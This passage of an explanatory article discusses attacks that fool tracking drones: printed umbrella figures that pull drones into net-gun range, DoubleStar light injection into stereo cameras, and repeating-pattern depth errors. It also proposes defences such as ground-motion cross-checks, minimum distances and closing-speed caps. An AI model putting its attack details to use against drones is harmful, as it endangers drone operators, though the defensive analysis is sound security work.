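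Xie and colleagues suspect that the drone never crashed because its software checks the state of its tracking. They cite DJI's documentation for app developers but report no experiment that isolates the effect of such a check. Centrum.cz nevertheless presents their guess as a conclusion from the flights.

Obstacle avoidance is at least as plausible an explanation, since the Mini 4 Pro had forward sensors and the drones that crashed had none. This explanation is also unproven, because a printed figure of fixed size should have stopped the drone short of the umbrella even without obstacle avoidance.

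If obstacle avoidance did prevent the crashes, it was still a poor defence against capture. A drone can stop safely 3 m from an obstacle and still be well within the 9 m range of a net gun. To prevent capture, the software would have to compare the measured distance with the following distance the operator set.

Centrum.cz writes that manufacturers would have to redesign the drones' perception or add sensors that measure distance independently of the camera. The Mini 4 Pro already had stereo cameras separate from its main camera, so extra hardware alone is not enough. New hardware may not always be necessary either, because a software update could make the follow mode use a drone's existing range sensors if they are good enough. The original Neo and the HoverAir X1 have no forward distance reading for such an update to use.

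### Stereo distances can be wrong too

*DoubleStar* (Zhou et al., USENIX Security 2022) showed that an attacker could create false obstacles by shining light into a drone's stereo cameras. The software matched different bright spots in the two images as if they were one object. The false obstacles appeared at distances between 0.5 and 16 m. The attack worked from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m in daytime.

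A DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 stopped when it detected a false obstacle 1 m ahead, even though the pilot was pushing it forward. In the ActiveTrack follow mode, another false obstacle made the drone drift off course. So by 2021, stereo readings could override the pilot and alter a tracking drone's path, but these results don't show that the readings set its following distance.

These errors make a drone move away, whereas a distance-pulling attack requires the measured distance to be too long. Zhou and colleagues could also create false distances longer than the true one, but they used the shorter ones to trigger the drone's avoidance system. Their attack could fail when the surrounding light exceeded 4,000 lux, and direct sunlight is many times brighter than that.

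In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to make distance estimates either too long or too short. One stripe looks much like the next, so the software may match a stripe in the left picture with its neighbour in the right one. In the earlier example, a matching error of 4 pixels would make a person at 12 m appear to be at 23 m or 8 m, depending on the direction of the error. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the researchers made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer.

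In a road test described in the University of Florida release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), half a second of false depth was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving system. According to the release, a small pattern in the right place can cause this error, and so can ordinary objects such as striped fences. The release lists drones among the machines that could be affected, but the road test used a car.

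Repeated patterns don't mislead every system. When *DepthVanish* tested a patch with a plainly repeated pattern, the predicted distance was 7.1 m and the true distance was 7 m. The two papers used different patterns and systems, so they don't contradict each other, but an attacker couldn't assume that any striped umbrella would work on any drone.

To defeat a drone that checks the distance estimated from its bounding box against a stereo measurement, a single printed pattern would have to shrink the box, keep the tracker confident and make the stereo distance too large, all while the drone approaches. Nobody has shown this. The requirements may conflict, because the regular stripes that can mislead stereo look nothing like the human figure that worked on commercial drones.

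Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and propose one that uses the similarity between possible matches to detect and suppress false depths. The university describes changing conventional software so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong distance, and making a corresponding change to the neural networks.

Combining sensors can help, depending on which sensors are used and how their readings are combined. Zhou and colleagues added infrared depth sensing to a stereo camera under attack, and the false obstacle remained, probably because the light used in the attack washed out the infrared pattern. They expected lidar to be a stronger safeguard but did not test it. Software that blends several readings into one estimate may pass on an error from any of them. Keeping the readings separate would let the software detect a disagreement, such as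 a stereo distance of 30 m and a lidar distance of 12 m.

### Checking the box against the drone's own movement

A drone without a range sensor still has some independent information about distance, because it can measure how far it has flown. Suppose it flies straight towards a person, from 12 m away to 9 m. If the person stands still, the box around them should grow by a third, from 142 pixels tall to about 189. If the box is still 142 pixels tall, either the person has moved back 3 m or the box no longer surrounds the same thing.

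The ground around the person's feet can show whether they have moved. A stone beside their feet stays there if they stand still, but ends up 3 m away if they have retreated that far. The software would follow such details from picture to picture and combine them with the drone's movement to work out where the person is standing. The umbrella changes what appears inside the box but not the grass or paving around it.

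An unchanged box implies that the person has retreated as far as the drone has advanced, whatever the starting distance. The software therefore doesn't need to know the person's height, but it does need a good measurement of the drone's movement, which can come from accelerometers, satellite positioning and cameras that watch the ground. DJI states that the Mini 5 Pro can use its cameras to hover to within 0.3 m horizontally, which suggests that it could measure a 3 m movement well enough.

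A person who crouches behind the umbrella may hide their feet. The software would then have to use the ground visible just below the umbrella, which is farther from the drone than the umbrella is. If the drone is 5 m up and the umbrella's lower edge is 1 m above the ground, the line of sight past that edge initially meets the ground 15 m from the drone. After the drone flies 3 m forward, that line meets the ground 11.25 m away. Despite this error, the contradiction would remain clear, because the stationary umbrella would appear to have moved 75 cm towards the drone's starting point, while the box would imply that it had retreated 3 m.

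The same reasoning limits how fast the calculated distance can plausibly change. In the earlier example, a jump to the 0.5 m tall figure raised it from 12 m to about 41 m, but a person can't move 29 m between two video frames. An attacker could make the box shrink gradually instead, but then the drone would approach only as fast as the person appeared to retreat. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, the drone would take nearly eight seconds to get from 12 m to 0.5 m away, which gives an operator time to react.

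This cross-check is a proposal based on geometry, and no published experiment has tested it against a distance-pulling attack. It would work poorly over water, fresh snow or long grass moving in the wind, where the software can't follow fixed points on the ground. It would also be harder for a small drone at 2 m, because the software would have to detect the contradiction after perhaps 30 cm of movement.

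It would also raise false alarms, for example when someone crouches, but these would do little harm if the drone responded only by keeping its current distance.

### Limits on speed and distance

The flight software could also restrict the drone's movements regardless of the tracker's output, most simply by enforcing a minimum distance from the target. This requires a measurement in metres that doesn't come from the tracker's bounding box, because a drone that misjudges its distance would also misjudge when it had reached the limit.

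No single minimum distance can suit every drone. A minimum of more than 9 m would keep a drone beyond the reach of a net gun, but it would make a selfie drone useless. A minimum of 1 m would help to prevent collisions but not capture. Setting the minimum relative to the chosen following distance would be more flexible. For example, a drone set to follow at 12 m could stay at least 10 m away until the operator confirms a closer approach.

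The drone also needs room to stop. If it closes at speed v, reacts after a delay t and brakes at a constant rate a, it travels

v t + v² / (2a)

before it stops. At 5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², this is 1 m plus 2.5 m, or 3.5 m in total. The table gives other speeds with the same delay and braking.

| Closing speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.3 m |
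| 2 m/s | 0.8 m |
| 5 m/s | 3.5 m |
| 8 m/s | 8.0 m |
| 12 m/s | 16.8 m |

A drone following a person at 2 m can't stop in time from 5 m/s, however good its sensor is. If it must stay at least 1 m from the person, it has 1 m to stop and should approach at no more than about 2.3 m/s. At 12 m it has more room, but a slow alarm can use up most of it. If the software takes a second to confirm an attack before the 0.2-second delay begins, the drone needs 8.5 m to stop and ends up 3.5 m from the umbrella.

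DJI says that the Neo 2 can track at up to 12 m/s but rates its forward sensing only up to 8 m/s. With the braking assumed in the table, 8 m/s is also the highest speed at which a drone could stop within the lidar's 8 m range. The match is partly luck, because DJI doesn't publish the drone's delay or braking. Still, DJI doesn't promise that the forward sensors work effectively when the drone tracks at speeds between 8 and 12 m/s.

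The Mini 5 Pro has more room to stop. DJI rates both its tracking and its forward sensing up to 15 m/s, and the drone can tilt by up to 38 degrees. If it tilted back that far while holding its height, it would decelerate at about 7.7 m/s², ignoring air resistance. It would then need 17.7 m to stop from 15 m/s, including a 0.2-second delay before braking, which is just inside the 18 m range of its stereo cameras.

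A speed cap should limit how fast the drone closes on the person, not its speed over the ground, because a drone following a cyclist may have to fly at 8 m/s just to keep the gap constant. When the umbrella draws a drone towards someone standing still, the box makes the gap appear constant while it closes at the drone's full speed. The cap would therefore need a range sensor or the cross-check with the ground.

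If the signals disagree, the drone could stop and hover. Software could also act on the shortest distance measured by any working sensor. To draw the drone closer, an attacker would then have to make every reading too large. But a single false near reading could still halt the drone or drive it away, as the light did in *DoubleStar*.

Hovering is not always safe, because a selfie drone that stops 1 m from the umbrella is still within reach of a person who steps forward. It should instead back away along the path it has just flown, where it met no obstacles. No published test has evaluated any of these limits against FlyTrap. A drone that retreats whenever its sensor readings conflict might also leave its user behind during an ordinary bicycle ride past a striped fence.
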